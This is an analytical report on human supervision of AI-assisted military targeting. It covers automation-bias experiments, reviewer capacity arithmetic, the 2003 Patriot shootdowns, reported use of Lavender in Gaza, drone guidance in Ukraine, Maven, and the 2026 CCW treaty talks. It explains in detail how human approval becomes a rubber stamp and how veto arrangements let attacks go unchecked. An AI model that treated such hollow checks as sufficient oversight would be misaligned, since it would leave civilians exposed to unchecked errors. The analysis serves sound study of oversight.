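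Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from following bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. That conclusion may be true, but the 45% is probably too high. The cadets' figure is a share of 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have received AI advice. If the 516 are all of those rounds, they include some in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping that answer would not have been a rejection of advice.

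### When people cannot check for themselves

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported far larger effects, using a task in which participants could not go back and check what they had seen. They saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's randomly chosen opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

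When the robot disagreed with them, 135 people in a university laboratory reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and 423 people online did so in 67.3%. The laboratory group's first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

People still changed their answers when the robot disagreed, even though it had introduced itself as fallible. They could look at the picture for as long as they wanted, but the extra time gave them nothing new to examine. Confidence did help. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain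 machine displayed its opinion in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble military target identification. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not directly find out that the robot was guessing. A crew that saw the results of its decisions would have a better chance of noticing that.

Experts who can see the image for themselves can still be misled by a wrong AI suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and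 from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. They could see the image throughout, but mammograms are hard to judge, and a confident suggestion can shape how a person sees an ambiguous patch. A blurred thermal image of a vehicle under trees may be more like the mammogram than like the cadets' aircraft.

### False alarms and long watches

Frequent false alarms make people ignore software they should use, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated drone experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which people responded to alerts more slowly and less accurately when many were false. Obvious mistakes do particular harm. In another experiment the paper describes, people who had seen an aid fail on easy targets relied on it less even for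 difficult ones, on which it performed perfectly.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore leave its users worse at catching the errors that remain. For example, a program might make 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, of which its reviewers catch 90 and miss 10. If engineers then reduce the errors to 20, but the reviewers relax and catch only 8, they miss 12.

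Fatigue adds to the problem. Smith and colleagues tested 41 active-duty personnel formally trained to search sonar images for threats on the seabed, and analysed results from 36. They stayed awake for more than 24 hours and completed four sessions. In three of the sessions, software highlighted possible targets, but it missed some real ones and marked some harmless objects. Detection accuracy held steady across those three sessions, but as participants tired, their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less.

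This result is troubling for a headquarters because commanders use such confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate a possible threat. A tired operator may be as accurate as before and still mislead the commander about which detections are doubtful. The experiment does not show that the software kept accuracy up, because the only session without it took place while everyone was fresh.

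### How many drones one person can supervise

Engineers call the number of robots one person can control "fan-out". Researchers estimate it from how long a drone can work between instructions and how long each interaction takes, according to *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets. In the simplest version, if each drone needs 20 seconds of attention every two minutes, one person can control six.

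That estimate assumes the operator always turns to the right drone at the right moment. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the time drones spend waiting, mostly because the operator hasn't yet noticed that they need attention. Their predictions fell by up to 67%, which would reduce the six drones to two. They also examined management by exception, which puts the human on the loop with a veto. This saves the time needed to approve each action, but the operator still has to notice when to veto one, and capacity still fell by 36%, to just under four drones in this example.

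Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can, based on an exercise that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held at an urban training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset directed small aircraft and ground robots. Body sensors and a statistical model estimated the commander's workload every few seconds, and only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates fell in the overload range.

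The commander could manage so many robots because most orders went to groups. The commander would ask for a survey of a building, and software chose the robots and planned their routes. When one commander had to select vehicles individually, the work became "red lined". Another time, the display lagged at least half a minute behind the robots, and the same commander recalled, "We were flying blind." The exercise tested only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. Printed tags stood in for fighters, civilians and bombs, so a robot only had to read a tag and look up what it represented. The results are good evidence that one person can direct the movements of 100 robots, but they provide very little evidence about whether that person could also judge as many attacks.

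Sudden changes in the number of drones also make supervision harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, participants did worse than when the previous clip had already shown that many. After a small reduction, they still felt much of the earlier strain.

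A crew faces this kind of jump when ten drones appear on the screen after a quiet watch. The experimental task was much simpler than drone defence, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most monitoring of this kind. They also reject a universal limit on swarm size, because the limit varies with the task, the display and the swarm's behaviour.

### Eighty targets an hour

For decisions about attacks, the time each check takes is a better guide to capacity than the number of drones. If software nominates 80 targets an hour and a proper check takes 60 seconds, one reviewer working without pause can check only 60 of them.

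If the reviewer must approve each attack in advance, the 20 nominations left unchecked each hour join a queue. After eight hours it holds 160 nominations, or two hours and 40 minutes of work. A target that the software nominates at the end of the third hour waits an hour for its check, by which time a mobile launcher has probably left. The headquarters can let old nominations lapse, which keeps the checks useful but gives up a quarter of the targets. If the reviewer has a veto instead, and attacks go ahead unless he or she objects in time, 20 attacks an hour proceed without a check.

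The drawbacks of each arrangement depend on the software's error rate. The following table assumes that one nomination in ten is wrong, that a 60-second check catches 90% of the wrong ones, and that the reviewer never rejects a real target. A reviewer who tries to keep up has only 45 seconds for each nomination, which is assumed to lower the catch rate to 70%.

| Arrangement | Real targets attacked per hour | Wrongful attacks per hour | Nominations without a check |
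|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance, 60 seconds each | 54 | 0.6 | 20, which wait or lapse |
| Veto, 60 seconds each | 72 | 2.6 | 20, which proceed |
| Approval in advance, 45 seconds each | 72 | 2.4 | None |
| Approval in advance, two reviewers, 60 seconds each | 72 | 0.8 | None |

The hurried reviewer lets through nearly as many wrongful attacks as the veto does, even though a person has approved every one of them. A report that a human had checked all 80 nominations would be true, but readers would not learn about these errors from it. Adding a second reviewer solves the problem in the example but requires another trained person on every shift.

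A reviewer with enough capacity on average may still fall behind when nominations arrive close together. If 54 nominations an hour arrive at random times and each check takes exactly a minute, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of four and a half minutes, even though the reviewer is idle for six minutes in the hour. If the veto expires after one minute, many attacks would go ahead before the reviewer reached them. A headquarters that uses a veto therefore needs either plenty of spare capacity or a rule that no attack proceeds without a completed check, but that rule turns the veto into approval in advance.

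### Which remedies work

The evidence that explaining each recommendation helps supervisors is mixed. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs make users engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A reviewer can check a recommendation against a second image from another sensor, but not against a confidence figure alone.

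The West Point experiment gives some support for showing operators a system's uncertainty, because cadets gave less weight to an adviser described as still under test. The public ignored the same information, so operators probably need training before such a label is useful. The experiment used one general description of the adviser and did not test a separate confidence figure for each target. Such a figure would help only if the software was wrong more often when it showed low confidence.

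Warnings can sometimes help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified tissue samples with an AI that gave wrong advice on one kind of sample, then classified more samples without it. A warning reduced how much they repeated the AI's errors when working alone. But Holbrook's robot also said that it could be wrong, and people deferred to it anyway. A warning probably helps more when people can look again at what they are judging.

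A forced delay, which makes the operator wait before approving, has weaker support. None of these experiments compared people with and without a delay, but Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Adding 15 seconds to each check would also mean the reviewer could check only 48 targets an hour instead of 60. The delay is worth having if the operator uses it to consult another source of information.

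Some designers want operators to record their own judgement before seeing the software's. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments all did this, and automation bias still occurred. The practice may still reduce the bias, and an experiment could test this by showing half of the participants the advice first.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each independently misses one false target in five, both will miss only 4%. But if the same plausible recommendation misleads both, the combined figure could be close to 20%. The second reviewer should therefore judge the evidence before seeing the first one's answer, particularly since the cadets changed their minds about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. These experiments did not test pairs of reviewers, but Adams and colleagues had two commanders share the swarm during one session,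 each with a separate area. One had a lower workload than in any earlier session, while the other felt busier because they had to coordinate.

The evidence for planting errors is indirect. People miss more mistakes when an aid is constantly accurate, so an occasional false target might keep them alert on ordinary shifts. Checking three planted targets an hour would take the reviewer three minutes. The planted targets would have to look like the software's real mistakes, because obvious ones could make operators distrust good advice. Engineers would also have to ensure that no planted target could reach a weapon.

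The evidence is most encouraging for training, subject to the reservations about the West Point comparison. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits. It also warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Training operators therefore solves only part of the problem if their display hides the evidence.

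### From volunteers to trained crews

Students, online volunteers, cadets and experienced radiologists all tended to follow wrong advice, and it would be surprising if air-defence crews did not. The strength of the tendency among those crews is much harder to infer. The cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, while Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot in most disagreements. Holbrook's measure includes cases where the robot happened to be right, but the gap is far too wide for that alone to explain it. Within each experiment, results differed by about ten percentage points between groups of people, while the difference between the tasks was several times larger.

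An experimenter who wants to predict how a crew will perform should prioritise a realistic task over representative participants. Students who work with the real display, the real time limit and typical errors may be a better guide than colonels who answer a questionnaire about pictures of wings. A realistic task with representative participants would be better still. Kahn and colleagues call for tests of non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who have more experience than a 22-year-old cadet and may be less familiar with AI.

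Neither group would face the consequences a crew faces in war. Fear of killing a friendly pilot might make an operator check more carefully or feel more tempted to let the software decide. Months of work with the same system could also have either effect, because a crew would learn where the software fails but might stop checking after a long run of correct recommendations.

The capacity calculation carries over more easily, because it does not depend on who the reviewer is. If a proper check takes 60 seconds, neither a veteran nor a student can complete 80 in an hour. The 60-second figure is uncertain, but a headquarters can measure the actual time by timing its own staff on cases where it already knows the answer.

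## What combat use shows about human approval

In combat, staff can seldom check themselves against cases with known answers. The evidence about human approval comes mostly from official inquiries, journalists' interviews and military statements. Inquiries are usually the best source, because investigators can question the crew and read the recorded data. The most detailed public inquiries concern the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

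### The Patriot shootings

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work with the Patriot air defence system as a US Army psychologist. Patriot has two modes: semi-automatic, with the operator in the loop, and automatic, with the operator only on the loop. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less that could be mistaken for a target. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles left too little time for semi-automatic operation, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War.

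On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and received no reply. The crew fired and killed both airmen.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew launched the missile but had very little information to check the symbol on the screen against. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the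 codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

The British board of inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

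The official sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. They may have measured from different moments. The crew could perhaps have asked the neighbouring battery what it saw if they had a minute, but with ten seconds they could hardly have done more than accept or refuse.

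After this accident, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before each shot. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

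The commanders had added a human step, but the officer who carried it out did not know, or did not remember, that it would release a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to stop the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command eventually decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

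### Rare errors that tests had already found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. But its largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack rather than a war with nine such missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties.

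Two wrongful engagements amount to about one in 20,500 of the 41,000 sorties, but 18% of the 11 engagements by American units. A system can misjudge friendly aircraft very rarely and still be wrong in a large share of its shots, because there are so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles. By the 3/*n* rule for clean trials, excluding an error rate of one in 20,500 would take about 61,500 friendly flights without a wrongful shot, far more than any exercise includes.

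Yet exercises and tests had found the underlying faults, because these were much more common than the accidents they eventually caused. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. A series of operational tests had also shown that Patriot's software misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley, developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's mistakes but never tested whether they could.

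According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills officers needed to track everything else in the air.

When the Army tested revised Patriot software in 2006, wrongful engagements of friendly aircraft like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent." Hawley adds that the request to release the software mostly ignored the human performance problems. Some things improved. The Air Force took over authority to approve Patriot shots, and trainees now learn to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley still thought the training was too short, and wrote that developers and users took the requirement for "positive human control" to mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

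### Target recommendations in Gaza

Unlike the Patriot inquiries, which had recorded data and a known outcome, accounts of Israeli targeting software in Gaza rest largely on anonymous officers, who commit a crime if they describe military technology without permission. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) quotes six intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They said a program called Lavender rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people.

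About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

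The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also said it individually assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike.

The Guardian's *The Machine Did It Coldly* relied on the same six officers, so it does not independently confirm their story. The Washington Post provides better support because it interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents. Its sources also described a program that scored people. They said that checking a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours, and that at the start of the war the military cut the human-derived intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One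 soldier said that some troops attacked without any corroboration, and another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male. Twenty seconds was therefore probably not the usual time for a check across the whole force, though it may have been in some units. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of the six officers also spoke to the Post.

The dispute is partly about what to call the software. A database that ranks people by likely membership is a prediction tool by any ordinary description. In a 2023 lecture that +972 obtained, an Israeli intelligence commander described software that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. But he was speaking about a conflict in 2021 and may have meant a different tool. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology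 to produce targets on a large scale.

The other part concerns what officers did. Officers say they had permission to skip what the IDF says its directives require. Quoting the directives does not settle what happened, because commanders can tolerate departures from rules that remain in force. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which would be a problem however long the reviews took.

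If the officers' account is right, the content of the check mattered more than its 20-second length. Checking a target's sex catches women whom the software marked by mistake but no wrongly marked men, however long it takes. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people means about 3,700 were wrongly marked, although the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

The 90% figure also applied only to the list that staff had sampled. One officer said that when targets ran short, the military lowered the score at which a person became a target, and the software began to mark police and civil defence workers. A lower threshold normally lets in more errors, so the old sample no longer showed how accurate the new list was.

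A shortage of people may not explain why the check was so cursory. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. Spending three minutes on each of 37,000 names would have taken them a little over six hours apiece, and spending an hour on each name would have taken about 123 hours apiece, or roughly ten 12-hour shifts. They also had other work, including work on buildings recommended by a second program, the Gospel, and a person's location has to be checked again shortly before a strike. Even so, the headquarters could have checked each person more carefully by attacking fewer people per day.

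The military told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced civilian harm. That may be true of some of them, since software that finds a tunnel entrance in satellite images can spare an analyst days of guesswork. But according to the Post's sources, reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human intelligence. Without knowing the source, a commander could hardly decide how much checking a finding needed.

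### Locked by a person or chosen by software

In Gaza, by all accounts, a person approved the strikes. In Ukraine, jamming can cut a drone's link to its pilot after the pilot has approved an attack, which raises the question of what happens next. Many attack drones now carry a small computer to guide the last stretch of the flight. The pilot places a box around a vehicle on the video screen, and the software compares each new image with the contents of the box and steers the drone towards the best match. The software can follow the pattern the pilot selected without identifying it as a tank.

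If the link fails 400 metres from the vehicle and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, nobody can call off the attack during the last 20 seconds, even if an ambulance pulls up alongside. If smoke hides the vehicle, a tracker that stops tracking preserves the pilot's decision better than one that switches to the next best match.

The same camera and computer could also let a drone choose its own target, but there is little public evidence that Ukraine has used such autonomous weapons. In January 2023 a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, Yaroslav Honchar, told the Associated Press that military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons. That October the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had found and attacked targets by itself, on a small scale. Saker had a commercial interest in making that claim, and no public inquiry has examined the attacks. If Saker's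 claim is true, the rule may have changed after January, or a unit may have ignored it.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a person approved a strike. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a guidance computer but usually not who selected the target, and the video may stop when the drone loses its link. The makers of the drones and the units that fly them hold most of the records.

There is more evidence that last-stage guidance is militarily effective. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that it raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures do not come from a controlled trial, and a hit on the wrong vehicle could count as a success. Still, a gain of that size explains why commanders want the technology, and why a rule requiring a live link until impact would put them at a serious disadvantage.

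### Maven in American operations

Maven, the platform that NATO headquarters use in exercises, has supported real American strikes since at least February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped to find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that a person checked every step involving AI. She also said that software the command tested for recommending weapons and the order of attack "frequently fell short" of human planners. This admission makes her assurance about human checks more believable, because officials rarely volunteer such results.

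The figures from 2026 are much larger. In court filings made public in June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated that the system had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. Maven was running a government version of Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Justice Department was fighting the lawsuit, which concerned an xAI data centre, so the government had a reason to stress how useful the model was.

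Two thousand targets in 96 hours is an average of one every 2.9 minutes, but the time an officer had to judge each one depended on how many officers were working at once. If 20 worked on separate targets at a time, day and night, each would have had about 58 minutes per target. With two officers, it would have been under six. Planners may also have studied many of the sites for years. The number of reviewers and the number of recommendations they rejected would show how much scrutiny the targets received, but the published figure includes neither.

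"Supported" is vague too. It could describe a language model that summarised intelligence reports or one that ranked the targets. Press reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, also do not establish what the model did. The reports led to a dispute over whether the company could restrict military uses of its model, and the Pentagon ended the company's $200 million contract.

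### What war adds to an exercise

Jamming in exercises usually stays within agreed limits, but in Ukraine the enemy chooses when to jam, often just before impact. Deliberate deception could be worse than jamming. The false track that led to Lieutenant White's death came from interference that no enemy had planned, and an opponent who understood Patriot's criteria might produce such tracks on purpose.

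War also lasts longer than an exercise. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the operator's problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An exercise that launches a target every half hour removes the boredom and therefore much of the difficulty.

Pressure from superiors is even harder to reproduce in an exercise. One officer told +972 Magazine that superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. He also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is a serious argument for software, since grief and anger do distort judgement. But the people who set the threshold and decided how much checking to require were grieving too.

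People regard mistakes differently when the numbers are large. An exercise director who sees one wrongful attack will probably stop and ask why. Officers who process thousands of names may come to treat errors as a percentage, and another of +972's sources described this attitude to Lavender's errors. Exercise staff could reproduce some of this by running a headquarters for several days without a break and setting a quota of targets. They could then watch which checks the headquarters staff drop first.

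### Protecting human agency

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) collects practices intended to prevent such failures. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled it from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 military, legal, technical and political specialists. They define human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect its use.

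The definition distinguishes the cases well. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready could have prevented the shot but did not foresee the effect of his order. The officer with 20 seconds per name could refuse a target, but the check gave him nothing to deliberate about. A Ukrainian pilot who has lost the link may understand what the drone will do but be unable to change it.

The project's practices cover nine stages in a system's life, from first idea to retirement. Its four overarching recommendations are to set boundaries early, keep information flowing between the people involved at different stages, prioritise education and training, and have each organisation decide how to apply the practices. The table compares some of the more specific practices with the cases.

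| Practice | Case | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Define the expected circumstances of use in advance | Patriot's worldwide missile criteria | Considerable: criteria written for Iraq might have excluded the Tornado |
| Set conditions for when a system needs re-testing | Lavender's reported changes of threshold | Considerable, if every change required a new sample |
| Train people continuously to cross-check outputs | Patriot crews trained in drills | Moderate: a crew without communications has little to check against |
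| Limit the speed of decision-making | Reported 20-second approvals | Small, unless the check also covers more than the target's sex |
| Record data during use, as aircraft "black boxes" do | Self-guiding drones in Ukraine | Useful to investigators only if the data leave the drone before it explodes |

Most of these recommendations are sensible, and the emphasis on early stages fits the Patriot record, in which designers and trainers made the important mistakes long before crews operated the system. The recommendation to pass information between stages also addresses the failure to get test results to the operators. But the Army's testers, and Hawley in a 1992 paper, had already given warnings, and nobody with the power to hold the system back acted on them. The project recommends communication and independent audits, and either would have been more useful if a bad result had automatically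 restricted the use of automatic mode.

The practices also rest on the judgement of specialists, and the project did not test whether units that adopt them make fewer wrongful attacks. They are voluntary, and the project distinguishes them from legal obligations. It also assumes that the people exercising agency intend to respect the principle of humanity, and its main concern is practices that weaken human agency unintentionally. If the accounts from Gaza are accurate, commanders knowingly weakened that agency because they wanted more targets, and better training for analysts would not have changed their decision.

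The project's advice to choose risk thresholds before development could help, provided that commanders could not relax them alone. An armed force could require a named official outside the targeting unit to approve any reduction in the evidence needed for an attack, such as the reported drop from two pieces of intelligence to one. The official would also have to record the reason and an expiry date. Commanders under pressure might still obtain approval, but an investigator would know who gave it.

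## The dispute over binding rules

An official outside the targeting unit can refuse a lower standard of evidence only if a rule gives them that power. Governments, campaigners and companies disagree about where such a rule should come from. Most states in the UN talks want a treaty. Some members of the US Congress want a statute, the Pentagon prefers policy it can revise itself, and the AI company Anthropic tried to set limits through its contract.

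### The case for a treaty and the case against

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols deal with particular weapons, such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Supporters of binding rules want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

The best argument for a treaty is that it lasts. A government can rewrite its own policy at any time, as President Trump's order to update the American directive showed. A party to a treaty has to give notice before it leaves, and the other parties can hold it to the text until it has left. A treaty would also give allies a common minimum standard, so American, British and Polish crews on a shared range would start from one rule instead of three. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states should avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations",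 according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

At the same meeting, Russia repeated that existing law is enough and added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States largely wants to leave controls to individual states, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. There is a good argument against new binding rules. A commander already breaks the law by sending a weapon into a town if it cannot tell a launcher from a school bus, whatever software it runs. A treaty written around the failings of today's software could also forbid a later weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

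Existing law gives much less guidance before an attack, when somebody has to decide how long a munition may search or whether it needs a working link. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore calls for any treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A weapon with the bus in its target profile could still destroy it after the change, whereas a tank remains a military object.

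The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not endanger the wounded and those trying to surrender. It warns that such weapons could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

### What the drafts asked of people

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of governmental experts that conducted the talks, called in December 2025 for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep autonomous weapons within the law. Under the draft, states should have a person assess the legal obligations. They should also limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. Finally, they should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.

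Those last words would have allowed a lot. The commander who sends a loitering munition over farmland has already set an area and a one-hour limit. A timer that disables the munition when the hour is up arguably satisfies the rule on deactivation, even though nobody could have stopped its dive at minute 40. The rule on changes to the mission would not have stopped engineers from retraining a drone's model in flight, as the AUKUS partners did, because people made those changes. A separate paragraph called for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets.

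At the experts' last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates argued over word order. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records two arguments for the change. Israel thought the old phrase would lead readers to expect continuous human control of a weapon in operation, and Britain said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force may need. Under the proposed wording, a limit programmed into the munition could more easily count as control even if nobody is watching, if a person judged beforehand that it would be enough. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns.

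Another proposed phrase would have required people to keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this could not work for air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and no operator could usefully intervene. The ICRC answered that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. A captain who switches on a missile defence for an hour over empty sea can control its effects without approving each shot. This position answers Singapore's practical objection but still rules out using the same defence over a busy airport.

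Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC argued that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, though the details will vary. It also pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

The group continued past its 4 September deadline and adopted its report by consensus early the next morning. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts to widely supported provisions. The table compares the report with earlier drafts.

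| Earlier drafts | Report adopted in September 2026 | Probable consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Control and human judgment | States can more easily count automatic limits as control |
| Operation that is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | References removed | States have less basis for asking one another about error rates and logs |
| Rules apply to design, development and use | References to design and development removed | Designers have less reason to consider human control while changes are cheap |
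| Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed | Opponents who object on grounds of human dignity lose support in the text |
| International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, as Human Rights Watch reads it | Human rights law, which governs police use of force, drops out |

The chair described the scope slightly differently, as international law applicable in armed conflict. He also said the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Testers could use that requirement, but an army could claim to understand its weapon without showing anyone a log. The July draft no longer included an earlier restriction to military targets, and the ICRC failed to get a ban on targeting people into it.

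Türkiye joined the consensus only after putting its own interpretation on record. According to the United Nations transcript, it understands "must" in the report as restating duties a state already has, and it said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The report left the next step to the Review Conference in November.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh was due to run from 16 to 20 November in Geneva. In October, an Ireland-led group of 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, asked the conference for a strict mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny reports that under their plan, experts would have met for 25 days in 2027 and delivered a draft protocol that year.

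The 128 parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that any one of them can stop a proposal by objecting. Russia used this power on the first morning to block the agenda.

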